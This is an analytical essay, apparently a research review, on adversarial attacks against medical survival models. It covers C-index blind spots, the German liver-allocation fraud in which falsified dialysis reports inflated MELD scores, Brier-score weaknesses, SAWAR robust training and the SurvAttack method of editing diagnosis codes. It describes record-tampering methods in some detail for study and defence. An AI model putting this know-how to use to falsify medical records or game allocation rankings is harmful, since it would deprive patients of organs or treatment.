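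Each patient in an uncensored cohort of n is in 2/n of the pairs, so with 1,000 patients the same attack would lower the C-index by only 0.002. Chance causes larger differences than this. If a model ranked 100 patients at random, its C-index would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.034. A test that looks only for a drop in the C-index is therefore unlikely to detect a single promoted patient.

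Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, raise a related objection for web search: Kendall's distance, the share of pairs that change order, treats swaps at the top and bottom alike. They add two other measures. "Top change" records whether the first item is different. Rank-biased overlap compares the top d items of the two lists at every depth d:

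RBO = (1 − p) × sum over d of p^(d−1) × (share of the top d that the lists have in common)

It is 1 for identical lists. A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. At p = 0.7, the value Goren and colleagues chose, the first three depths carry about two thirds of the weight. The table shows the measures for four attacks on the perfect list of 100.

| Attack | C-index | Beds that change hands | Largest move | RBO |
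|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last patient moves to first | 0.98 | 1 | 99 places | 0.48 |
| 10th and 11th swap | 0.9998 | 1 | 1 place | 0.999 |
| Top ten reversed | 0.991 | 0 | 9 places | 0.11 |
| All patients below the top ten reversed | 0.19 | 0 | 89 places | 0.99 |

The attack that sharply lowers the C-index doesn't change who gets a bed. Swapping the 10th and 11th patients gives the last of ten beds to a different patient, but barely changes the C-index, the largest move or the rank-biased overlap. If ten beds are available at once, the hospital should count how many of the top ten patients have changed. If the number of beds varies from day to day, it should repeat the count for each likely number. Order within the top ten also matters if the patients have to wait their turn. A large move is still worth investigating because someone may have altered that patient's record.

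A hospital can also ask how large a change to the records would give the last bed to a different patient. Goren and colleagues define pairwise robustness as the smallest change that lifts a lower-ranked document above a given higher-ranked one. For a weighted sum, they prove that this change is at most slightly larger than the distance between the two records, because the attacker can copy the higher-ranked record and improve the copy a little. A much smaller change is usually enough. An attacker who can alter both records needs a budget of just over 0.04 to swap patients B and C from the cardiovascular study. If B has the last bed and the attacker can alter only C's record, C can take the bed with a budget of about 0.085. A certified bound on who is in the top ten would rule out such a swap within the stated budget.

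Combining several attacks into one score can again hide a weakness. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends the work on candidate and query attacks, and averages a model's resistance to nine attacks, including one that pushes the first result out of the top few. A model that resisted eight attacks completely and failed the ninth completely would score 89 out of 100, even if the ninth were the one that deprives a patient of a bed.

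When many people each try to promote one item, they can also make the whole ranking worse. Goren and colleagues studied a contest in which 52 students wrote documents for 31 search queries and revised them over eight rounds. The students didn't know the ranking function, but they saw the previous round's ranking and earned bonus marks for ranking high. The share of documents relevant to their queries fell during the contest, although no student was trying to make the search results worse.

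### The German liver transplants

In 2012 the German press reported that doctors had falsified medical records to move their patients up the waiting list for livers. The list ranked patients by a survival model, though not a neural network.

Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands, allocates organs in eight European countries. After the most urgent cases and patients who needed several organs, it ranked liver patients by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). Rosenau (2013) gives the formula:

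MELD = 10 × (0.957 · ln(creatinine) + 0.378 · ln(bilirubin) + 1.12 · ln(INR) + 0.643)

Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver fails, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The weights come from a Cox model. The MELD score is ten times that model's risk score plus a constant, so ten extra points multiply the predicted hazard by about 2.7. The score runs from 6 to 40. According to BGH (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a patient's chance of dying within three months is 1 percent at a score of 6 and 98 percent at a score of 40.

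According to the judgment, if a patient had two sessions of kidney-replacement therapy, such as dialysis, in the week before the creatinine test, the rules set creatinine to the maximum of 4.0 mg/dl, whatever the laboratory had measured. In six of the cases before the court, a transplant surgeon in Göttingen had exploited this rule by arranging for Eurotransplant to receive reports of two sessions that never took place.

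*Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Otto, 2013) gives the example of a patient with a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 8.5 and an INR of 1.8. The formula gives a score of 22.8, rounded to 23. Falsely reporting the creatinine as 4.0 raises the score to 34.4, rounded to 34. This multiplies the predicted hazard by about 3.2 and moves the patient ahead of everyone with a true score from 24 to 33.

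The size of the gain doesn't depend on the other two blood values, but its effect on the ranking depends on the patient's starting score. Saxony's medical association (Sächsische Landesärztekammer) reported 38 manipulated cases in Leipzig in 2010 and 2011 and found that patients with mid-range scores benefited most. This makes sense, since a patient near the top has few people to overtake, and a patient with a score of 10 is still far down the list after rising to 21.

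According to Otto, methods other than false dialysis reports included adding urine to blood samples, sending another patient's blood, putting extra citrate in the test tubes and giving patients an anticoagulant. The laboratory could measure these samples correctly and still produce a misleading result.

According to the BGH, the surgeon aimed to improve his patients' chances of getting a liver. The trial court found no sign that patients or third parties had paid him improperly, and it did not find that he was mainly trying to increase his number of transplants. *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023) puts more weight on institutional pressure. Rehsmann interviewed the head of another clinic involved in the scandal, who described surgeons competing over how many transplants they had performed. She writes that the Göttingen case had shown a link between high transplant numbers and financial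 incentives. The two accounts are compatible, because a hospital can reward a surgeon for each transplant without any patient paying a bribe.

An anonymous phone call to the German organ transplantation foundation exposed the Göttingen manipulations. Auditors then looked for implausible laboratory values, sudden jumps in MELD scores and doubtful dialysis reports. The magazine New Matilda, in *German Organ Racket Busted*, reported that one clue was urea, which rises when the kidneys fail but was normal in many of the supposed kidney patients. Urea isn't in the MELD formula, so nobody had needed to falsify it. The broadcaster DW reported allegations that a doctor in Regensburg had falsified the data of more than 20 patients as early as 2004 to 2006.

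The auditors checked 1,182 patients at all 24 German liver programmes. Otto reports rule breaches in 296 cases, 219 of them at four centres. Göttingen had breaches in 79 of 105 cases, or 75 percent. Rehsmann describes that 75 percent as falsified records, but Otto counts all breaches, including transplants for patients who hadn't abstained from alcohol for the required six months.

The courts acquitted the Göttingen surgeon of attempted manslaughter, partly because he had trusted that the first patient he pushed down the list would get another liver in time. A higher place on the list also brought an earlier offer but did not guarantee a transplant. Centres often declined livers, and about 35 percent of the livers allocated in Germany between October 2008 and October 2011 went through a faster procedure in which centres chose the recipient themselves.

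Germany now audits transplant programmes even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. The Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, a report by the audit commissions, records 58 completed audits in the year to November 2025. A confidential office has accepted reports of irregularities since November 2012.

### How far the comparison goes

A false dialysis report, like a candidate attack, aims to raise one item in a ranking by changing that item's own inputs. But raising creatinine from 1.2 to 4.0 more than triples it, a far larger change than the small budgets in the image experiments allow. The change escaped notice because dialysis is common in patients this ill. A test whose budget limits only the numerical size of a change would miss this attack.

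The doctors didn't need a gradient either, because the formula was public and had only three inputs. The easiest way to raise the score was to use a dialysis rule that replaced a measured value before the formula was applied. A robustness test that starts with the three numbers entered into the formula would miss that weakness, and training the model to resist small perturbations wouldn't remove it.

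The correct order is also harder to establish here than in the image experiments, where the original ranking is the reference and any change counts as damage. The BGH notes that MELD scores did not always reliably reflect urgency, partly because they disadvantaged patients with little muscle and partly because laboratories measured the same blood values differently. Eurotransplant still had to follow the scores, even if a patient lower on the list was known to need the liver more. A false report could therefore, in principle, have moved a patient closer to the place that their condition justified, but the patients it pushed down had no chance to argue their own case.

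## Attacks on survival curves through the likelihood and the hazard

A MELD score ranks patients, but a doctor choosing a treatment may need a probability. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) gives the example of treating patients conservatively if their five-year survival probability is above 80 percent. An attacker can change that decision without changing the patient's rank. For example, a patient with a constant hazard of 0.05 per year has a five-year survival probability of 78 percent. If a perturbation lowers the risk score by 0.13, the probability rises to 80.3 percent and the patient gets the conservative treatment.

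### A date, a level and calibration

The attacker in that example cares only about the curve's value at one date. Another might want to raise or lower the whole curve, or to spoil the model's calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Doubling every patient's predicted hazard leaves their ranking by risk unchanged but squares every survival probability, so a group with a 70 percent chance of being event-free at six months appears to have a 49 percent chance.

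The same perturbation changes predicted survival much more at some dates than at others. Patient B from the cardiovascular study has a predicted mean time of 5.77 months, and a budget of 0.1 per covariate lets an attacker lower B's risk score by 0.13. This raises B's predicted chance of being event-free from 84.1 to 85.9 percent at one month, from 36.8 to 41.6 percent at 5.77 months, and from 1.6 to 2.6 percent at two years. With a constant hazard λ, a small shift δ in the risk score changes S(t) by about λt · exp(−λt) · δ, which is largest when λt = 1, at the predicted mean time. Decisions that depend on survival near that date are therefore the easiest to change.

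### The integrated Brier score

The C-index can't detect a change in level, so researchers also use the Brier score, which is a squared error for probabilities. At a chosen date t, it compares each predicted survival probability with what happened, counting 1 for a patient who was still event-free and 0 for one who had had the event:

BS(t) = average over patients of wᵢ(t) · (1(tᵢ > t) − S(t | xᵢ))²

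The weights wᵢ correct for censoring. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), a patient who had the event by t gets a weight of 1/G(tᵢ), and one still under observation after t gets 1/G(t), where G is again the probability of being uncensored. A patient censored before t gets zero, because their status at t is unknown. The integrated Brier score is the average of BS(t) over a range of dates, and a lower score is better.

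To illustrate, suppose each of the five patients from the censoring example has a constant hazard that gives their predicted time (4, 6, 7, 5 and 8 months for A to E), and the date is six months.

| Patient | Status at 6 months | Weight | S(6) | S(6) with all hazards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | event at 3 months | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| B | censored at 5 months | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| C | event-free | 1.875 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
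| D | censored at 2 months | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| E | event-free | 1.875 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The Brier score is 0.24 before the attack and 0.48 after it, while the C-index stays at 1. The weights add up to five because A, C and E are weighted to represent B and D as well. An attacker could set B's or D's probability at six months to any value without changing the score. D's curve affects the Brier score only in the first two months, so the score is nearly as insensitive as the C-index to predictions for patients who left early.

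A small increase in Brier score can erase a model's advantage over a baseline that ignores the covariates. In scikit-survival's comparison on German breast-cancer data, a Cox model has an integrated Brier score of 0.189. Giving every patient the same Kaplan–Meier curve, estimated from the cohort without covariates, scores 0.217, and predicting 50 percent every time scores 0.247. An attack that raised the Cox model's score by just 0.03 would therefore make it worse than the Kaplan–Meier curve. A random survival forest, which averages the curves from many decision trees, has a slightly higher C-index than the Cox model (0.692 against 0.688) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.192).

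The Brier score can be improper, meaning that a wrong prediction can have a better expected score than the true probabilities. According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), Brier scores with censoring weights are generally improper when censoring depends on the covariates, and in simulations a wrong survival curve has scored better than the true one. An attack could then make the curves less accurate while improving the score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) develops an alternative that, when the censoring time is known, sums the squared error only up to that time.

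*Stop Chasing the C-index* (2025) surveyed published evaluations of survival models and found that most rely on the C-index. An attack study that also relied on it would report no damage from the doubled hazards.

### Curves that cross

In a Cox-type model, a patient with a higher risk score has a lower survival curve at every date. Models such as DeepHit don't assume proportional hazards, so two patients' curves can cross. Suppose patient P's risk is mostly in the first few months, while patient Q's comes later. The model predicts each patient's chance of being event-free at four dates, and straight lines connect these predictions to form the curve.

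| Measure | P | Q | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-free at 3 months | 0.70 | 0.90 | P |
| Event-free at 6 months | 0.60 | 0.70 | P |
| Event-free at 9 months | 0.55 | 0.45 | Q |
| Event-free at 12 months | 0.50 | 0.25 | Q |
| Median time (months) | 12.0 | 8.4 | Q |
| Area under the curve to 12 months | 7.80 | 8.03 | P |
| Expected mortality | 2.16 | 2.65 | Q |

Expected mortality is the sum of −log S(t) over the four dates, so it puts a lot of weight on the low survival probabilities at the end of the curve.

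An attacker who knows which measure the hospital uses can target only that measure. Lowering Q's probabilities at three and six months by 0.04 each reduces Q's area to 7.79. This makes Q rank as more urgent by area, but the ranking by every other measure in the table stays the same.

The choice of measure can make a large difference even without an attacker. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2022) uses "C-hacking" for inappropriate comparisons of survival models by concordance, whether deliberate or accidental. Examples include computing several versions of the C-index and reporting only the most favorable, and reporting different versions under the same name. The kind most likely to happen by accident is turning survival curves into risk scores without saying how.

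A Cox model and a random survival forest were trained on two thirds of a dataset of 300 laboratory rats and tested on the rest. Each model's predictions are the same in every row of the table below.

| How the curves were compared | Cox model | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability at the forest's worst date | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Survival probability at the forest's best date | 0.859 | 0.897 |
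| Mean time, curve left incomplete | 0.141 | 0.104 |
| Mean time, curve dropped to zero after the last date | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Expected mortality | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Antolini's C-index | 0.852 | 0.757 |

The Cox model's curves don't cross, and it scores the same 0.859 in three of the six rows. The forest's score depends on the date and the summary. The very low values come from computing a mean from curves that hadn't reached zero when the study ended. For the Cox model, this gives exactly 1 − 0.859, or 0.141, because the ranking is completely reversed. The calculation presumably included only event times within the study, so a rat likely to outlive the study got a short mean time. Changing the summary can therefore lower the C-index from 0.859 to 0.141 without any attack, a drop that would look impressive if it were reported as the result of one.

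Antolini's C-index does not require choosing a date, because it compares each permissible pair at the time of the earlier event. P's curve is lower than Q's at three months, but Q's is lower at nine months, so the model ranks the pair correctly if P has the event first at three months or if Q has it first at nine. No single list could be right in both cases, so a hospital that has to rank P and Q still needs a way to summarize each curve. Sonabend and colleagues recommend choosing the method before running the experiment, and they find expected mortality the most robust way to turn curves into risk scores. Attack studies should also use the same method before and after the attack. Reporting the forest's score at its best date before an attack and its Antolini C-index afterwards would show a drop of 0.14 even if the attack had no effect.

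### The direction of a likelihood attack

An attacker who wants to spoil the whole curve can maximize the loss that trained the model. For most survival models, this is the negative log-likelihood. An observed patient contributes the probability density of the event at t, which is the hazard at t times the probability of getting that far. A censored patient contributes only the probability of being event-free at t. Both cases fit into one formula:

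ℓ = ∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du − e · log h(t | x)

If the hazard is a constant λ, this becomes

ℓ = λt − e · log λ

The attacker changes λ through the covariates. In a Cox-type model the covariates act on the logarithm of the hazard, so let η = log λ. The first term is then t · exp(η), whose derivative is λt, and the derivative of the second is −e. Together they give

dℓ/dη = λt − e

This is the model's expected number of events by time t minus the number that occurred. A positive value means that raising the hazard increases the loss. The table shows which direction of change in the hazard increases the loss for three patients, each with a constant predicted hazard of 0.1 per month and therefore a predicted mean time of 10 months.

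| What happened | λt − e | To increase the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Event at 4 months | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | lower the hazard |
| Event at 15 months | 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 | raise the hazard |
| Censored at 4 months | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | raise the hazard |

For a patient whose event was observed, a small attack pushes the prediction further in the direction it was already wrong, just as with squared error. For a censored patient, the attack always raises the hazard. Making the patient look healthier would improve the fit, since we know only that the event hadn't happened by the time of censoring. An attacker who wants a censored patient to look less urgent therefore can't use this loss.

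The gradient can also point the wrong way if the budget is large. Raising the log-hazard by δ changes the loss by λt · (exp(δ) − 1) − eδ, which grows exponentially for upward shifts but at most linearly for downward ones. For the patient with the event at 4 months, a downward shift of 1 raises the loss by 0.75, and an upward shift of 1 lowers it by 0.31. But a shift of 3 raises the loss in both directions, by 2.6 downward and 4.6 upward. Upward becomes the better direction once the attacker can multiply the hazard by about 13. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it would still lower the hazard.

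### When the attack also spoils the order

Among the five patients in the Brier example, the gradient is −0.25 for A, +0.83 for B, 0 for C, +0.4 for D and +0.125 for E. A likelihood attack therefore makes A look less urgent and B, D and E more urgent. For A, B and E, these are also the directions that harm the C-index. If the attacker can shift each log-hazard by 0.25, A's predicted time rises to 5.1 months, B's falls to 4.7 and E's to 6.2, while C's stays at 7. A's predicted time is now later than B's, and C's is later than E's, so the C-index drops from 1 to 0.5.

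The match is weaker when two observed patients both had their events earlier than predicted, because the attack lowers both their hazards and may not change their order. This is common in heavily censored data, where the predicted mean times can be longer than the study. Every observed event then comes earlier than predicted, so the attack lowers every observed patient's hazard and raises every censored patient's. If the shifts are about equal in size, the C-index can fall very low while the observed patients keep their order relative to one another.

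### SAWAR's loss

SAWAR is a training method meant to limit such attacks. Potter and colleagues apply it to a Cox-type model with a constant hazard, λ = exp(G(x)), where G is a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its basic loss adds a ranking term to the censored likelihood. For each permissible pair in which patient i had the event first, the ranking term is

exp( −[ F(tᵢ | xᵢ) − F(tᵢ | xⱼ) ] )

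where F = 1 − S is the predicted probability that the event has happened by tᵢ. If the model gives i a probability of 0.6 and j a probability of 0.3, the term is 0.74. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is 1.35. For a censored patient, the ranking term and the likelihood pull an attacker in the same direction, because raising the hazard makes both worse.

Ordinary training minimizes this loss L on the original records. Adversarial training instead minimizes the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

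minimize over the network's weights: max over permitted x̃ of L(x̃)

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a realistic network. FGSM and PGD give a lower bound, because a worse perturbation than the one they find may exist, while SAWAR uses an upper bound.

### Bounds through the network

The upper limit comes from CROWN-IBP, a method from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). In interval bound propagation (IBP), each covariate starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer of the network computes new intervals that contain all its possible outputs. For patient B's linear risk score at ε = 0.1, this gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.68. With a baseline hazard of 0.1 per month, B's chance of being event-free at six months must then lie between 31 and 40 percent for any attack within the budget.

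These limits are exact for a single weighted sum but can be loose for a network. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as if they varied independently and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over several layers.

CROWN reduces the problem by bounding the output with linear functions of the input, so terms such as x − x cancel. CROWN-IBP saves computation by using intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output. The result is still only an upper limit on the effect of an attack. For one network trained this way on small photographs, PGD caused errors on about 40 percent of the test images, while the bounds could not rule out errors on 50.5 percent, so the true worst-case error rate lies between the two.

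SAWAR mixes the two losses:

L_SAWAR = κ · L(original records) + (1 − κ) · upper limit on L(perturbed records)

With κ = 1 this is ordinary training, while κ = 0 trains the network only on the worst case. The network can then easily limit the worst case by relying less on the covariates, at the extreme by giving every patient the same curve. Potter and colleagues chose κ = 0.5 and introduced the perturbations gradually, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 over 30 passes through the training data.

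### The tests

Potter and colleagues trained models on ten medical datasets from SurvSet, a public collection. These range from 146 men with prostate cancer to 7,874 people in a study of blood proteins and mortality (flchain). A fifth of each dataset served as the test set. They compared SAWAR with five other ways of training:

- DRAFT, a neural survival model that also combines a likelihood with a ranking loss but has no protection against perturbations
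- training on records with random noise
- training on FGSM perturbations
- training on PGD perturbations
- AAE-Cox, a Cox-type network combined with an autoencoder (a network that learns a compressed version of each record)

The "adversarial" in AAE-Cox refers to two networks that compete during training. Nobody perturbs its training records.

Two tests followed, both with budgets from 0 to 1: an FGSM attack on the loss, and a test the paper calls "worst-case", which replaces each patient's hazard with the upper bound from CROWN-IBP. The table gives each method's average C-index rank across the ten datasets, where 1 is the best of six. It leaves out training on noise and training on FGSM.

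| Test | ε | DRAFT | PGD training | AAE-Cox | SAWAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.05 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| FGSM | 1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Maximum hazard | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum hazard | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Maximum hazard | 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

SAWAR did even better on the integrated Brier score, with an average rank of 1.3 under FGSM at ε = 0.5 and 1.0 under the maximum hazard. (The paper's table of Brier scores under FGSM mistakenly repeats the C-index figures, so the scores for individual datasets are missing.) Robustness also seems to have reduced performance little on unperturbed data, where SAWAR's C-index was on average 1.6 percent higher than DRAFT's, though it was lower on a few datasets, such as the retinopathy trial (0.647 against 0.669).

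Under the maximum-hazard test, SAWAR's average gain in C-index over DRAFT rose from 1.6 percent at ε = 0 to 92.5 percent at ε = 0.8. Most of the gain at ε = 0.8 comes from the flchain dataset, where the C-index was 0.115 for DRAFT and 0.866 for SAWAR. This 653 percent gain contributes 65 of the 92.5 points. A study of zinc and oesophageal cancer (0.284 for DRAFT and 0.763 for SAWAR) contributes another 17. On the leukaemia data, SAWAR did worse than DRAFT, with 0.524 against 0.596. Percentages also exaggerate gains from a C-index far below 0.5, since reversing DRAFT's ranking on flchain would have given 0.885.

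### Why the maximum hazard is not the worst case

The maximum-hazard test raises every patient's hazard, so the C-index falls only because some hazards rise by a larger factor than others. An attacker who wanted to reduce the C-index would raise some hazards and lower others.

Potter and colleagues' own results show how much this matters. On the Framingham heart data at ε = 1, SAWAR's C-index was 0.721 under the "worst case" but 0.149 under FGSM. The "worst case" therefore wasn't the true worst case, which must be at least as damaging as any particular attack with the same budget.

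The maximum hazard is also not always the worst case for the likelihood. At ε = 1, SAWAR's loss was higher under FGSM than under the maximum hazard on three datasets: Framingham (1,960 against 1,670), the Australian AIDS data (584 against 553) and French kidney transplants (924 against 789). This is because a moderate rise in the hazard improves the fit for a patient who had the event earlier than predicted. The maximum hazard is the worst case only for the narrower goal of making each patient's survival curve as low as possible.

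The test's design also favours SAWAR. SAWAR's training lowers an upper bound from CROWN-IBP, which teaches its networks to have tight bounds. The other networks weren't trained this way, so their bounds may be far above anything an attacker could reach. AAE-Cox's loss on Framingham at ε = 1 was 2,380 under FGSM but about 10²⁶ under the maximum hazard. Both tests push the censored patients' hazards up, so the direction alone doesn't explain the gap. FGSM is a weak attack and surely misses some of the damage, but loose bounds probably explain much of the rest. Running PGD on the hazard itself would help settle this, because it would produce actual perturbed records with high hazards.

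FGSM is the fairer test of the two, and its results are more modest. The following are averages of the paper's C-indices over the ten datasets.

| ε under FGSM | DRAFT | PGD training | AAE-Cox | SAWAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.1, SAWAR clearly improves on DRAFT, whose ranking becomes no better than chance, but AAE-Cox does almost as well as SAWAR without training on perturbed records. At ε = 0.5, the largest budget used in its training, SAWAR's C-index is above 0.5 on only two of the ten datasets. At ε = 1, PGD training has a better average rank than SAWAR (2.7 against 3.2), but the ranks mean little because every method has failed.

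The small budgets are also the realistic ones. Potter and colleagues illustrate ε = 0.1 with a change in a patient's weight from 70 to 72 kilograms. On that scale, ε = 1 would add 20 kilograms and move every other covariate by a full standard deviation too. But 149 of the 186 input columns in the ten datasets are yes-or-no columns made from categories such as sex or treatment, and even a perturbation of 0.1 gives them values that no real record could contain. The results are therefore better evidence of how the networks behave than of what a forger could do to a medical record.

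Potter and colleagues report that SAWAR's overall advantage is statistically significant. Their test treats each combination of dataset, budget and perturbation type as a separate comparison, up to 240 of them. But they trained one network per method on each dataset, and the same network's results at ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5 are hardly independent. Ten datasets provide much less evidence than 240 independent comparisons would, and the smallest has a test set of only about 30 patients.

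The evidence for calibration is weaker still. Potter and colleagues show that the average of SAWAR's individual survival curves lies close to the Kaplan–Meier curve, but a model that gave every patient the Kaplan–Meier curve would match it perfectly without distinguishing between patients. They do check for this problem, and find that SAWAR's individual curves are spread about as widely as DRAFT's. But a wide spread doesn't show that each patient has the right curve. The Brier scores are better evidence, because they compare each patient's prediction with that patient's outcome.

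SAWAR assumes a constant hazard, so it also leaves out attacks that make survival curves cross. Potter and colleagues plan to extend the method to a Weibull model, which lets the hazard rise or fall over time. If all patients share the same Weibull shape parameter, their hazards stay proportional and their curves still can't cross, so protecting a model like DeepHit, whose curves can cross, would take a different extension.

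## SurvAttack: reversing a cohort's order by editing medical records

SAWAR's tests shift every covariate by a fraction of a standard deviation, which makes little sense for a medical code, because a record either contains the code for a heart attack or doesn't. SurvAttack, which Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues published in December 2024, edits whole codes to put as many pairs of patients as possible in the wrong order. It is a black-box attack, so the attacker needs only the model's predicted times for edited records, not its gradients.

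### Removing, adding and replacing codes

The patients in the experiments had five visits each and an average of 66 codes. The diagnosis codes came from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and the drug codes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system. Both systems are trees in which related codes share a parent.

SurvAttack can remove a code, add a "synonym" of a code already in the record, or replace a code with a synonym. Two codes count as synonyms if they are neighbours in the tree and usually appear together, with a co-occurrence ratio of at least 0.75. In one edit, SurvAttack replaced N05CA, the ATC code for plain barbiturates, with N05CD, the code for benzodiazepine derivatives. Both belong to N05C, hypnotics and sedatives. (The co-occurrence figure printed for this edit belongs to two other codes, C09DA and C09DX, which are for blood-pressure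 drugs.)

"Synonym" is a loose term for these replacement codes. In the ICD-9 tree, a new heart attack (410) is close to an old one (412) and angina (413), so an attacker using the tree alone could change the code for an old heart attack to the code for a new one. The co-occurrence rule narrows the choice, but it suits additions better than replacements. If most patients with one code also have another, adding the missing code makes a record look more typical. Real substitutes, such as two sleeping pills that a doctor chooses between, seldom appear together, so the rule tends to exclude them.

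### How much a record may change

SurvAttack has no fixed limit on the number of edits. A neural network, the encoder, turns the original record V into a list of numbers E and the edited record V* into a list E*, and the similarity of the two records is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

SI = (E · E*) / (‖E‖ · ‖E*‖)

It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The attack must keep it at 0.90 or higher.

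Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues prefer this to a "naive count of perturbations", which is reasonable because one changed diagnosis can matter more than five changed vitamins. But the encoder can still allow many edits. In their case study, SurvAttack made 11 edits to the record of a patient with 44 codes.

| Visit | Codes before | Removed | Replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
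| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 34 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The attack removed six of the original codes and added nine new ones. Counting each code in each visit separately, the two versions share 38 of 53 entries, or 72 percent. Their similarity according to the encoder was 0.96, so the attack could still have made more edits. CoxCC's predicted time for this patient fell from 6.03 to 4.32. The true time was 6.86, so the error tripled.

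Whether 0.96 is high depends on the similarity the encoder typically gives two unrelated patients. If that were 0.8, a limit of 0.90 would let the attacker go halfway from one patient to another. The encoder also compares only codes, so its score doesn't reflect that a patient with a newly added heart attack has none of the blood tests a real heart attack would have produced. No experiment had doctors try to pick out the edited records, which would have been the most direct test of whether the edits are as subtle as Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues intend.

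### Choosing the edits

SurvAttack first tries every removal and every addition on its own. For each one it records the change in the predicted time, ΔF, and the similarity SI of the edited record to the original, and combines them into a score:

h = ΔF · exp(λ · SI)

The constant λ sets how much similarity counts. Suppose λ is 5. Removing one code lengthens the predicted time by 0.5 and leaves a similarity of 0.98, so h = 0.5 × exp(4.9) = 67. Adding another lengthens it by 0.6 but leaves a similarity of 0.92, so h = 0.6 × exp(4.6) = 60. The attack tries the removal first, although the addition has the larger effect. With λ = 1, it would try the addition first. All permitted edits have similarities between 0.90 and 1, so at λ = 1 the exponential factor for one edit can exceed that for another by at most 11 percent.

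To lengthen the predicted time, the attack works down the list from the highest score. To shorten it, the attack reverses the signs before sorting. The rules for each edit are:

- An addition stays if it moves the predicted time in the wanted direction. If it takes the similarity below 0.90, the attack undoes it and stops.
- For a removal, the attack also looks for the best synonym to put in the code's place. It keeps the removal or the replacement, whichever moves the predicted time further within the similarity limit.
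- The attack ends once the predicted time reaches its target. (This test is in the text but missing from the printed pseudocode.)

This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best-looking edit at each step and never plans ahead. Suppose a model predicts an early event whenever a record contains either of two heart codes. Removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so neither removal looks useful, and the search misses that removing both would lengthen the predicted time. SurvAttack can therefore show that a model is at least this vulnerable, but not that it is safe.

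An attack on one patient took about 18 seconds on average.

### One edit session per patient

To disrupt the order of a whole cohort, SurvAttack edits each patient's record once, which takes less than 18 hours for the test cohort of 3,549 patients. The cohort has up to 1.85 million pairs that could count toward the C-index, so trying to flip them one at a time, at 18 seconds each, would take about a year.

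SurvAttack begins with the censored patients, for whom only a shorter predicted time can lower the C-index, and shortens each predicted time as far as the similarity limit allows. The longest predicted time left among them becomes the first target. SurvAttack then goes through the observed patients in turn, moving each one's predicted time to just above the current target. That new time becomes the target for the next patient.

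Of five new patients, J and K are censored, and L, M and N had their events at 2, 5 and 8 months. All predictions start in the right order. Suppose that edits can shorten a censored patient's predicted time by 5 months, and that each observed patient's predicted time ends up half a month above the target.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted time before | Censored patients lowered | Earliest event first | Latest event first |
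|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | censored at 9 months | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K | censored at 12 months | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L | event at 2 months | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| M | event at 5 months | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| N | event at 8 months | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| **C-index** | | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |

After the first stage, the target is K's 4 months. If SurvAttack takes the observed patients from earliest event to latest, L goes to 4.5, M stays at 5 and N drops to 5.5. All six pairs with a censored patient are then in the wrong order, but L, M and N are still in the right order. Starting with N instead gives 4.5 for N, 5 for M and 5.5 for L, which puts every pair in the wrong order.

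Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues want to reverse the cohort's order. Yet their description of the strategy sorts the observed patients in ascending order of true time, which would push the C-index up toward 1. The pseudocode and figure caption mention sorting but don't give a direction. Their code probably used descending order, because the attack lowered the C-index among observed patients below 0.5 on all four models, to as low as 0.393 for N-MTLR.

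### The kidney-injury test

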